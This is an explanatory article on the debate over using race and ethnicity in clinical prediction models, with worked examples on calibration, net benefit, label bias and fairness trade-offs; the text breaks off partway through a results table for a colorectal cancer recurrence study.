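# Race and ethnicity data in clinical prediction models: the case for and against collecting and using them

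## What is recorded, what models do with it, and what is in dispute

A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate a risk, for example of dying after an operation or breaking a hip within ten years. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to test, treat or operate on. Some models also use the patient's race or ethnicity. Since 2019, doctors, statisticians and medical societies have argued over whether models should do so. Whether hospitals should record race and ethnicity at all is a separate dispute.

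The dispute is hard to settle because race data can correct a model's errors or build a prejudice into it. An older equation for kidney function raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this adjustment delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. In contrast, race corrects errors in a recent model of heart disease among drug users. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of White patients. Deleting race from that model would make it underestimate the risk of a Black patient with an average prediction by about 3 percentage points.

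### What the record holds

Race and ethnicity are social categories. Race usually refers to groups that people distinguish by ancestry and appearance, and ethnicity to groups with a shared origin, language or culture. The groups and the boundaries between them differ between countries and change over the decades. In the United States, "Black" includes both a nurse who arrived from Lagos last year and a family that has lived in Georgia since the eighteenth century.

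Racial categories follow genetic differences only loosely. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020), which represents heart and chest surgeons and defends the use of race in its own models, accepted in a letter to Congress that people differ more genetically within racial categories than between them. It added that the groups may still differ biologically, including in their risk of certain diseases. Much of what race predicts about health comes from other sources, such as income, housing, quality of care and discrimination. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* therefore treats race in a surgical model as a possible proxy for social conditions that the developers did not measure.

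Race or ethnicity is usually recorded at registration, when a clerk asks the patient or the patient ticks a box on a form, though sometimes the clerk guesses. US hospitals mostly use the federal census categories, often with "Hispanic or Latino" as a separate question. Many European hospitals record no ethnicity. The entry in a research database may differ from the patient's answer, because large datasets often re-sort answers into a few broad groups and fill gaps by inference from surname and address, a practice that *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes. One patient's records can also conflict, so Shiekh, Williams and Axson (2025), in *Development of an algorithm for ethnicity recording*, compared rules for working out the most likely ethnicity of 54 million patients from English general practice and hospital records.

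Race and ethnicity, like sex, religion and disability, are protected attributes, which means the law forbids or restricts treating people unequally because of them. A model that predicts different risks for two patients who differ only in a protected attribute needs a justification that a model using blood pressure does not.

### Input, check and statistics

A hospital can use race and ethnicity data in three ways, which people often conflate when debating the subject. It can include race as an input to a prediction model. It can leave race out of the model but use it afterwards to check whether the predictions are equally good for each group, which is called a fairness audit. It can also measure unequal care without a model, by comparing waiting times, surgery rates and deaths across groups.

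The Society of Thoracic Surgeons uses race as an input to some of its models. Its statisticians have compared the accuracy of those models for Black patients with and without race as an input. In 2020, the society promised hospitals expanded reports on their results by race and social status.

A hospital can record race and use it to check a model's predictions without making it an input to the model. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk, leave race out of the formula. The association still used race as one dimension for evaluating the calculator's performance, according to *Together To Catalyze Change*, a report on medical societies' reforms. In this approach, developers have each patient's race in the research data but leave it out of the formula, then compare predictions with outcomes for each racial group. A doctor who later uses the calculator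 never enters the patient's race. The American Psychiatric Association (2020) made a similar distinction between descriptive statistics, where it considered race vital, and prescriptive clinical guidelines, where race can worsen inequities.

A hospital needs race data to check how a model performs for each racial group, even if the model itself does not use race. This is the reasoning behind a proposal to record ethnicity for every intensive-care patient. Models that never used race also need this check. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* collected public comments in which an academic organisation pointed to the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure with no race term. Several studies had found that the score mispredicts deaths among Black and White patients in a pattern that could divert resources from Black patients.

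### How a model is built and used

To train a model, developers gather records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as death, cancer or hospital admission. A computer then searches for the weights that bring the predicted risks as close as possible to the labels. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the result has this form:

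$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, each $x$ is an input and each $b$ is its weight. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, the chance that the outcome occurs divided by the chance that it does not.

A race-aware model has an input $x$ for race that equals, for instance, 1 for patients recorded as Black and 0 for everyone else. In the study of cocaine and methamphetamine users, the weight on this input was 0.11, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.11}$, or about 1.12. This effect is small compared with the gap of 15 percentage points between the groups, so the other inputs must account for most of the gap.

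A race-blind model has no term for race, but it may still carry information about race. Horsfall and colleagues note that insurance status and patterns of illness can act as proxies. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites image models that predict race with high accuracy from chest X-rays in which people see no sign of it.

Training also reproduces errors in the labels. Suppose the label is hospital admission, and patients in one group are admitted less often than equally sick patients in another because they live further from a hospital or doctors take their complaints less seriously. The model will predict lower risk for the first group, and its predictions will look accurate when developers check them against the same records. This problem is called label bias, which means that the label misstates patients' need by different amounts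 in different groups. A race term can make the bias worse because it lets the model reproduce the gap in admissions exactly.

A risk estimate usually affects care through a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient is offered a test or treatment. For example, the US version of the fracture calculator FRAX first calculates a woman's risk as if she were White, then multiplies the result by 0.43 if she is Black, as Sherri-Ann Burnett-Bowie of Harvard Medical School explained in TechTarget's *Reassessing the use of race in clinical algorithms*. A US guideline recommends treatment when the ten-year risk of hip fracture is at least 3%. A White woman with a calculated risk of 5% therefore qualifies, but a Black woman with the same answers to every other question does not, because the multiplication lowers her risk to 2.15%. She would need a risk of about 7% before the multiplication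 to qualify.

### How to tell whether a model is wrong

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a model gives each patient a 10% risk of an outcome. It therefore predicts 10 outcomes, but 15 patients have the outcome.

The model is badly calibrated for these patients. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who have the outcome, and here the ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 15 to 10, or 1.5. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Adult Cardiac Surgery Database Quality Improvement Series Webinar* (2026) teaches hospitals to calculate the same ratio and gives an example from the latest national data, in which deaths after bypass surgery were 1.23 times the number that the society's 2018 model predicted. The society rescales its models with every new batch of data so that the predicted and observed totals match.

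Matching totals can hide errors within groups. Suppose the 100 patients above all belong to group A, and the model also gives a 10% risk to each of 100 patients in group B, of whom 5 have the outcome. The model predicts 20 outcomes across the 200 patients, and 20 occur, 15 in A and 5 in B. Overall calibration is perfect, but subgroup calibration, the same agreement within one group, fails in both. A model that uses race could predict 15% for A and 5% for B, which is the statistical case for including race as an input. This argument assumes that the outcome labels are accurate. If group B really had 15 cases and doctors missed 10 of them, the model would learn the 5% rate and underestimate risk for future patients in group B.

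If the decision threshold is 12%, none of the 100 patients in group A gets treatment, although their real risk of 15% exceeds it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model places above the threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share it places below. The 100 untreated patients include 15 with the outcome. If group A has another 45 patients with the outcome whose predictions exceeded 12%, the model placed 45 of 60 above the threshold, so its sensitivity in the group is 75% and its false-negative rate is 25%.

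How much those 100 patients lose depends on how bad unnecessary treatment is. Net benefit is the gain from correct treatments minus the harm from unnecessary ones, with the treatment threshold setting their relative weight. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 12% or more accepts 88 unnecessary treatments for 12 correct ones, so each unnecessary treatment does 12/88 as much harm as a correct one does good. Treating all 100 would give a net benefit of 15 − 85 × 12/88, or about 3.4. The wrong predictions therefore harm this group as much as if 3.4 patients who needed treatment had missed it and no one had been spared unnecessary treatment.

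AUC, the most widely reported measure of a model's quality, would not reflect any of this. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Statisticians call this ability "discrimination", a sense unrelated to racial discrimination. Since AUC depends only on the ranking, a model could understate every risk in group A by a third and keep the same AUC within that group.

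The calibration slope measures a different error, in how spread out the predictions are. Statisticians fit a line relating the outcomes to the predictions on the log-odds scale of the formula above, and the ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. For example, patients given a risk of 2% might actually have a risk of 4%, and patients given 50% a risk of 40%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. A slope of 1 does not guarantee good calibration, because a model that understates everybody's log-odds by the same amount also has a slope of 1.

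### The movement to remove race

Adjusting a clinical result by the patient's race is usually called race correction. The practice goes back to nineteenth-century lung measurements that a plantation physician used to defend slavery. Medical students started the present movement against it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi date the movement's start to 2019 and say it gained momentum with the murder of George Floyd the following year.

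The best-known critique of race adjustment appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the summer of 2020. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) argued that race-adjusted algorithms may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minorities. They proposed a milder remedy than the paper's reputation suggests, asking clinicians to judge whether each correction was likely to relieve or worsen inequities and specialties to revise their tools where necessary.

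Within months, the US House Ways and Means Committee wrote to seven professional societies about the matter. Reform then proceeded field by field. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. They add that by May 2026, medical societies had removed race from the standard equations for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk, and from the calculator that estimates the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving to do the same. However, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the race-free kidney equation unevenly.

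Two societies refused to remove race and ethnicity from prediction models, one for thoracic surgery and one for fractures. Both said that removal would reduce accuracy too much, and that this would harm the minority patients the reform was meant to help.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator put a low-risk White patient's risk of death in bypass surgery at 0.492%; changing the race to Black raised it to 0.586%. Vyas and colleagues called this an increase of nearly 20% that could steer minority patients away from surgery. The society answered that the difference amounts to less than one death in 1,000 operations and would dissuade nobody. It also argued that some of its models, without race, would understate Black patients' risks even after allowing for poverty, and that surgeons would then give those patients false information when asking for their consent.

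These two replies are hard to reconcile for low-risk patients, because a difference too small to deter a surgeon is also too small to mislead a patient. The society's stronger argument concerns hospitals, which its models are also used to rate by the ratio of observed to expected deaths. If a hospital's patients were all Black and low-risk, and their expected deaths were calculated using the estimate for White patients, the hospital would appear to have 19% more deaths than expected. The society feared that such hospitals would respond by turning Black patients away.

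Two expert bodies disagreed over whether FRAX should use race to predict fractures. In April 2024 a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (2024) found that US FRAX rests mainly on data from older White women, and it advised dropping race. Burnett-Bowie, its co-chair, said that only two studies of FRAX in diverse populations had met the review's criteria, and that one of them had mostly White participants. The International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024) rejected the advice. It cited rates of major fractures 49 to 67% lower among Black Americans than among White women, a range that includes the 57% reduction built into the factor of 0.43. It argued that a single model for everyone would lose at least as much performance as one that ignored previous fractures, and would expose non-White patients to unnecessary treatment.

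These bodies were partly answering different questions. Lower fracture rates in a whole group are good evidence for some adjustment on average, but they do not show that the adjusted predictions are well calibrated for Black women who already have several risk factors. The task force looked for evidence of that calibration and did not find it. It also wanted a calculator to consider what happens after a fracture, since some groups with low fracture rates have higher rates of disability and death after one.

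### Who holds which view

Almost no one in the literature argues that every model should use race. The two societies that kept it as an input defend it where data show that it improves accuracy, and the surgeons say they will drop it if that improvement disappears.

Others want race left out by default. The American Academy of Pediatrics has been reviewing more than 400 of its policies and guidelines to eliminate race-based medicine. PREVENT's developers left race out partly because readers might take its inclusion to mean that differences between racial groups are genetic. Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania, whose team reviewed the evidence on algorithms and disparities, says developers should avoid race and, if they use it, should explain what it stands for and why they use it. Her team also found that many algorithms, including some that use race, reduce disparities.

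A third camp wants to decide model by model whether to include race. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context. A panel of 14 experts and stakeholders then issued guidance, known as GUIDE, against removing race before examining the effects. Horsfall and colleagues endorse this approach and use it to distinguish models by purpose. When a model helps a patient and doctor decide on a prostate biopsy, the main danger is that it is less accurate for some groups than for others. When a model sets priorities for scarce organs, giving an organ to one patient denies it to another, and accurate predictions may still produce an inequitable distribution.

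## Theory: when adding race must improve calibration, and when it need not help patients

In the previous section's example, a prediction of 10% was right overall but wrong for both groups. The error arises because a race-blind model combines groups with different risks.

### A race-blind risk is an average over groups

Let $x$ stand for everything a model knows about a patient apart from race, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. Let $r(x,g)$ be the true risk of patients in group $g$ who have inputs $x$. With unlimited data, a race-blind model learns the average of these risks:

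$$r(x)=\sum_g P(g\mid x)\,r(x,g)$$

The weight $P(g\mid x)$ is the share of patients with inputs $x$ who belong to group $g$, so the largest group has the most influence on the average. If all groups have the same risk at $x$, the average is right for every group and adding race doesn't change the prediction. If two groups differ, the average is too low for one and too high for the other.

A race-aware model learns $r(x,g)$ directly, so given enough data and an accurate label, it is calibrated in every group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, tested this on simulated data. When risk differed between groups for patients with the same inputs, adding group membership generally reduced the error of the predicted risks, except where the group could be predicted from the inputs. Net benefit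 also rose, although a gain in sensitivity often came with more false positives.

An audit can miss the errors of a race-blind model. Suppose the model understates risk for young smokers in group B and overstates it for old non-smokers in the same group. If both kinds of patient get a prediction of 10%, the errors can cancel, making the model look well calibrated for group B at that prediction.

### What the correction is worth to patients

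In a hypothetical population of 10,000 patients who are identical on every model input except race, 8,000 are in group A and have a 6% risk, while 2,000 are in group B and have a 12% risk. Doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is at least 7.5%. A race-blind model estimates everyone's risk at 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% = 7.2%, so doctors treat nobody. A race-aware model estimates group B's risk at 12%, so doctors treat all 2,000 of its members.

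To value this change, count the benefit of treating a patient who would have the outcome as one unit, and assume that treatment costs every patient the same in side effects and trouble. A threshold of 7.5% implies a cost of 0.075 units, because benefit and cost must balance at the threshold. Of the 2,000 patients in group B, 240 would have the outcome. Treating the group therefore gains 240 − 2,000 × 0.075 = 90 units per 10,000 patients. (The net benefit formula in the previous section charges the cost only to patients who did not need treatment, and gives 97 for the same decision.)

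If group B's risk is instead 8%, the race-blind risk becomes 6.4%, and again nobody gets treatment. The race-aware model still leads doctors to treat group B, but the gain is only 160 − 150 = 10 units. The difference in risk between the groups has shrunk by two thirds, but the gain has shrunk by eight ninths, because group B's risk is now just above the threshold, where treatment is hardly better than no treatment. If group B's risk were 7.4%, there would be no gain. The race-blind model would still be miscalibrated, but correcting it would not change anyone's care.

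Which group benefits depends on whether the average risk is above or below the treatment threshold. With the original risks of 6% and 12% and a threshold of 7%, the race-blind model assigns everyone a risk of 7.2%, so everyone is treated, including 8,000 people in group A for whom treatment does more harm than good. Here the race-aware model helps group A by sparing them unnecessary treatment, for a gain of 80 units.

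The economists Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, proved the general version, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023. Let $u_1(p)$ be a patient's expected health with treatment when the risk is $p$, and $u_0(p)$ the expected health without it. A doctor who knows the patient's group picks the better option for each group. A doctor who does not know it picks one option for everybody. The average of the best results is at least as large as the best average result:

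$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\max(u_1(p_g),\,u_0(p_g))\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}_g[u_1(p_g)],\,\mathbb{E}_g[u_0(p_g)]\big)$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. A doctor who knows race can always ignore it, so cannot do worse on average. The two sides of the inequality differ only if knowing race would change the treatment for some group. Manski and colleagues also showed that the gain equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by the average gain among those patients. In the first example, that is 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.009 per patient, or 90 per 10,000.

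The proof applies to any input that changes the predicted risk, so race need not be biological or cause the disease. It stops applying to race once a better measure makes race redundant. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, drew the stronger conclusion that leaving out race "would harm patients of all races". That does not follow from the inequality alone, since group A loses nothing in the first example. Every group is harmed only if the race-blind average puts some members of each group on the wrong side of the threshold. This is plausible in a large population but has to be checked for each model.

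### When the other inputs already reveal race

The weights in the average can be very uneven. Suppose the inputs include a chest X-ray, and 98% of the patients with a certain kind of image belong to group B. If the risk is 6% in group A and 12% in group B, the race-blind prediction for these patients is 0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 12% = 11.9%, which is almost group B's risk.

Pfohl and colleagues use the term "subgroup separability" for the case where groups barely overlap in their inputs other than race. In their simulations of this case, race-aware and race-blind models were equally well calibrated. Deleting the race field from such a model loses almost no accuracy, but it also does little for anyone who objects to race-based predictions, since the model still gives each group its own risk.

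The result applies to models flexible enough to pick up the pattern and trained on plenty of data. It does not apply to a logistic regression on age, sex and four blood tests, because patients of all groups share most combinations of those values. Even then, how much race helps depends on the outcome being predicted. In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that race improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but made little difference to predictions of who earned more than $50,000.

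### Small groups, wrong records and new populations

Both proofs assume that each group's true risk is known, but real models have to estimate it from limited data. Suppose a group has a true risk of 10%, and a race-blind model estimates it at 7%, an error of 3 points. If the developers have only 50 patients from the group and use their observed rate instead, the new estimate will be off by more than 3 points, by chance, in about 48% of samples.

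*When Personalization Harms* (2022) found clinical models that performed worse for some groups after developers added group attributes, and it criticises the belief that such additions can only improve a model. The harm could go unnoticed unless someone checked combinations such as race and sex together. Fitting a separate model for each group can correct a poor fit, but it needs even more data. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, adding race as an input made the predictions fairer, but separate models brought no further benefit, probably because the groups were small. In contrast, Pfohl and colleagues found that income predictions for the census category "Other" remained miscalibrated with race as an input, and that a separate model corrected them.

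Errors in recording race weaken the result but do not necessarily overturn it. In the first worked example, suppose that clerks record a quarter of group B as A and a tenth of group A as B. The 2,300 patients recorded as B then include 800 from group A, and their combined risk is 9.9%. A model trained on the same records predicts 9.9%, which is correct on average for the patients recorded as B, but the gain from using race falls from 90 units to about 55. Manski and colleagues quote fracture experts who compare race with self-reported alcohol use, which still predicts fractures even though patients understate how much they drink.

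This defence requires the errors in recorded race to be the same in the training data and at the hospital. If developers trained the model on patients' own answers and the hospital gives it clerks' guesses, the model will predict 12% for people whose risk is 9.9%. Manski and colleagues concede that their analysis does not cover patients whom the clinic would classify differently from the study. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) examines that problem.

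A race term that is accurate for one population can also be inaccurate for another. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses an American Heart Association score that predicts deaths in hospital from heart failure. Black patients in its training data died less often than others, so the score gives them a lower risk. One possible reason is that patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to be admitted to specialist care, and fewer Black patients see one. The Black patients in the data may therefore have had unusually good access to care. In a hospital that mainly serves poor and uninsured people, the score might understate Black patients' risk and direct intensive care away from them, and more data from the original hospitals would not fix this.

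### When the label is wrong

Label bias is the most serious of these failures because the usual checks cannot detect it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 20% of each needs hospital admission. The hospital admits 90% of those who need it in group A and 60% in group B, and nobody else. The recorded admission rates are therefore 18% for group A and 12% for group B.

A race-blind model trained on these records predicts 15% for everyone. A race-aware model predicts 18% for group A and 12% for group B, exactly matching the records. If the hospital offers a follow-up nurse to patients with a predicted risk of at least 14%, both groups qualify under the race-blind model, but only group A qualifies under the race-aware model, even though group B's need is just as great.

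The race-aware model is also less accurate about need. The race-blind prediction is 5 points too low in both groups, while the race-aware prediction is 2 points too low in group A and 8 points too low in group B. The average squared error rises from 25 to (4 + 64)/2 = 34.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, found a general condition for this reversal. Let $Y$ be the true outcome and $\hat r$ the race-aware prediction of the recorded one. Among patients with the same $x$, adding race changes the squared error by

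$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r\mid x)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat r,Y\mid x)$$

If the covariance is zero or negative, adding race can only make predictions of the true outcome worse. In the example, the groups have equal need, so the covariance is zero and the error rises by the variance, which is 9. With two groups, adding race lowers the error only if the gap in the label is in the same direction as the gap in need and less than twice as large. If need differs by 4 points, recorded admissions can differ by up to 8 before adding race increases the error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that extra inputs generally help when the errors in the label are purely random.

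The choice of label can even give an input the wrong sign. In an example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, two people have the same arrest record, but the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there lead to arrest more often. A model trained to predict arrests still gives that person the higher risk. The same can happen with past admissions. If two patients have identical records, the one from a group that hospitals turn away more often was probably sicker, but a model trained to predict admissions will give that patient the lower risk.

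Coots and colleagues describe the best-known medical case, a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same need, so better calibration to costs would not have helped Black patients. At the score that qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

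*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* describes a case similar to the worked example. Its models predicted admission for emergency patients differently with race than without it, and the study warns that including race may lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for certain groups. It suggests that race may be better suited to auditing such models than to prediction. Admission records alone are not enough to tell whether a group with fewer admissions needed them less or doctors admitted its members too rarely. The first explanation favors keeping the race term, and the second favors removing it.

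Effective treatment distorts outcome labels too. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that if doctors treat one group more often and the treatment works, fewer of that group's members have the recorded outcome. A model trained on those records could rate the group as low-risk and recommend against the treatment that lowered its risk.

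The remedy is to measure the outcome in a way that does not depend on access to care. Coots and colleagues built a diabetes model from a national survey that included a blood test. If they had relied only on doctors' diagnoses, they would have underestimated the risk for people who rarely see a doctor. Many outcomes have no such test, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that the choice of inputs then often rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

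### Why calibrated models make unequal errors

Even with perfect labels, a model that is calibrated in every group will usually fail another common fairness criterion. Suppose that in both groups, a test detects a disease in 80% of people who have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those who do not. In group A, 5% of people have the disease, and in group B, 15% do. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the test is positive for 135 in A, of whom 40 are ill, and for 205 in B, of whom 120 are ill.

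A race-blind model gives everyone with a positive test the pooled risk, 160 out of 340, or 47%. If doctors offer a biopsy when the risk is above 40%, they miss 20% of the ill people in each group, so the false-negative rates are equal. But the 47% is wrong for both groups, because the real risk after a positive test is 30% in group A and 59% in group B. A race-aware model gives the correct risks, but 30% is below the biopsy threshold, so nobody in group A is offered one. The false-negative rate is then 100% in group A and still 20% in group B.

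Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is nearly unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

- Predicted risks are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average prediction in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average prediction in both groups.

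The last two generalise equal error rates. All three can hold together only if the model predicts every case perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies to every way of calculating a risk, so by itself it is not an argument for or against using race as an input. It does mean that unequal error rates alone don't prove a model is bad.

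Coots and colleagues applied a published lung cancer risk model to data from a large screening trial. At the recommended screening threshold of 2% risk, the model missed 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people. Bringing all four rates to about 15% would require lowering the threshold to 1.1% for Hispanic people and raising it to 2.3% for Black people. Doctors would then scan Hispanic people who can expect more harm than benefit and turn away Black people who would benefit.

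This is a strong argument against equalising error rates by moving thresholds, provided that the risks are accurate and 2% is the risk at which scanning becomes worthwhile for every group. If the model understates risk among Hispanic people, the 44% results from that error, and the right response is to correct the model.

### Whether the purpose of the model matters

Manski and colleagues hold that clinical care should aim for the best expected health for each patient, and that unequal treatment is acceptable if it serves that aim. In their example, the best dose of a treatment is 4 for Black patients and 2 for White patients, which gives health scores of 8 and 10 respectively. Giving everyone a dose of 3.5 would close the gap but lower both scores to 7.75.

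They also respond to the argument that race predicts illness because of racism. In an extended version of their model, society can first spend money on prevention, and doctors then treat whoever falls ill. They define prevention broadly, to include minimum wages and anti-discrimination law. They argue that prevention is the place to fight the causes of unequal risk, and that doctors should still use the most accurate risk estimate available, even when the risk has unjust origins.

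The model assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else, which is reasonable for statins but not for scarce donor kidneys. For kidneys, the proof would still show that the most accurate predictions maximise total benefit, but not that each patient gains from them.

Basu (2023), in *Use of race in clinical algorithms*, replaces the utilitarian aim with equality of opportunity. Under this theory, health differences caused by circumstances beyond a person's control are unjust and society should compensate for them, while those caused by effort among people in the same circumstances are acceptable and society may reward them. Basu assumes that race is purely social and often stands in for circumstances such as exposure to racism.

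Whether to use race depends on what a model is for. A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient already has a condition, such as gallstones. Basu concludes that it should include race, because omitting it leads to errors that differ by race. A prognostic model predicts the future, and for these models Basu's answer depends on how the prediction is used. Basu's example, in *This One Factor Could Make Or Break How Useful AI Will Be*, is kidney transplants. If the aim is to find the patients who will die soonest from kidney failure, the model should include race, because it helps to identify people whose circumstances make them vulnerable. If the aim is to give kidneys to those who would live longest with them, including race can count past disadvantage against a patient a second time.

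Removing race does not fully solve that last problem. Basu, quoted in Healthcare Economist, says that discrimination is likely to be part of any algorithm that rewards expected outcomes, and that including race makes it worse. To avoid this discrimination, a hospital would have to change the rule for allocating kidneys.

Manski and Basu therefore agree about diagnosis and about most predictions of who is at risk. They disagree about models that rank patients by expected benefit. Coots and colleagues mention one that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, largely for social reasons, so a version that uses race may predict a smaller gain for them. On Manski's view, the smaller predicted gain is relevant information about the patient, while on Basu's it penalises people for the conditions they have lived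 in.

Basu's scheme is hard to apply when an allocation rule weighs urgency and expected benefit together, because race would belong in one half of the formula but not the other. Basu's conclusions also rest partly on simulations. According to the University of Washington's *UW Professor Anirban Basu Addresses ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ With New Study*, these included errors in outcomes, inputs and race, none of which changed the basic result. The theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows that this cannot hold for every error, because adding race to a diagnostic model trained on sufficiently biased diagnoses will make it worse, whatever the model's purpose.

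### The objection to judging people by group averages

Some critics reject race as an input even where it improves health on average, because they hold that it is wrong to judge a person by the average of a racial group. An essay in Nautilus describes a medical student who helped evaluate a Black patient with diabetes and dangerously high blood pressure. The student knew that the team could not recommend the drugs it gave everybody else. This restriction was based on a series of decades-old studies in which Black participants had responded poorly to the standard treatment, and it took no account of how this patient responded.

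This fails as an objection to averages in general, because every predicted risk is the average of a group of people who share some recorded facts. In the first worked example, a race-blind model gives a patient in group B a risk of 7.2%. That figure is also an average, and four fifths of the people included in it belong to group A. Leaving out race replaces a narrower average with a broader one that fits the patient less well.

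The objection is stronger when it concerns race in particular. Jones and Cerdeña, two critics of Manski and colleagues, told The EDU Ledger that using race in medicine legitimizes the concept of race, and Jones added that it encourages people to think race is real. If so, the harm falls on people who never see the doctor who uses race, and a model that includes only the health of treated patients omits it. Manski and colleagues reply that opponents must explain why this harm outweighs the loss in quality of care. That demand is fair, but it applies to both sides. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

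The seriousness of the wrong also depends on the decision. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes "polar" predictions, where everyone wants the same result, from non-polar ones. Everyone wants the loan, the donor organ or release from jail, so a race term that counts against a person makes them less likely to get something they want. Statins are different because people don't want them for their own sake, and a patient deciding whether to take one has an interest in the most accurate risk estimate. The paper argues that much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from carrying over an objection that belongs to polar cases. This supports Manski's position on individual treatment, but the objection still applies to the allocation of scarce organs.

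The objection also applies to Basu's approach. Race is only a rough guide to disadvantage, so a model that uses race to compensate for it will favour some people who were not disadvantaged and miss some who were.

Some members of a group can also lose from a prediction that is accurate for the group as a whole. Suppose that group B's 12% in the first example is the average of 1,000 people at 18%, perhaps from families with a long history in the country, and 1,000 at 6%, perhaps recent immigrants. Treating all 2,000 still gains 90 units, but the first half gains 105 and the second loses 15. The second half would have been better off under the race-blind model. Manski and Mullahy themselves regard race as a temporary input, to be dropped once researchers can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. If the hospital recorded whatever separates the two halves of group B, doctors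 could treat only the 1,000 people at high risk, which would raise the gain to 105 without using race in the model.

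## The same patients, modelled with and without race

How much race improves a particular model depends on the data, so researchers have to measure it. They build the model twice from the same records, once with race and once without, and keep every other input the same. They then compare each version's predictions with what happened to the patients in each racial group.

The comparison is fair only if the models are tested on patients who were not used to fit them, since a model looks more accurate on the patients it was fitted to. Some teams set aside a third or a half of the patients for testing. Others use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the patients into five parts, fit the model to four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every patient has a prediction from a model fitted without them.

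Modelling the same patients with and without race isolates the effect of the race field on predictions. It doesn't test whether the recorded outcomes are valid labels, because both versions of the model are scored against them.

### Colorectal cancer that comes back

After surgeons remove a colorectal tumour, a patient's predicted risk of recurrence can decide how intensively doctors check for it. Sara Khor of the University of Washington and colleagues compared ways of predicting that risk in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (June 2023). They used records of 4,230 patients who had surgery between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large insurer with its own hospitals. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8%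 of Black patients.

The race-blind model had a perfect calibration slope of 1.00 overall, but the slope among Black patients was 1.51, with predictions too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Adding race and letting its effect vary with cancer stage brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09. Both estimates for Black patients are uncertain because there were only 554 of them, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.08 to 1.93 without race and 0.76 to 1.45 with it.

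Khor and colleagues then assumed that doctors would intensively follow up everyone with a predicted recurrence risk of at least 5%. They chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table gives the results without race and then with it. Net benefit is shown as a percentage of the maximum, which a model would reach by selecting exactly the patients whose cancer returns.

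| Group | Missed recurrences (%) | False positives (%) | Net benefit (%) | Net benefit of following up everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 → 7.9 | 69.1 → 64.1 | 62.7 → 60.4 | 50.5 |
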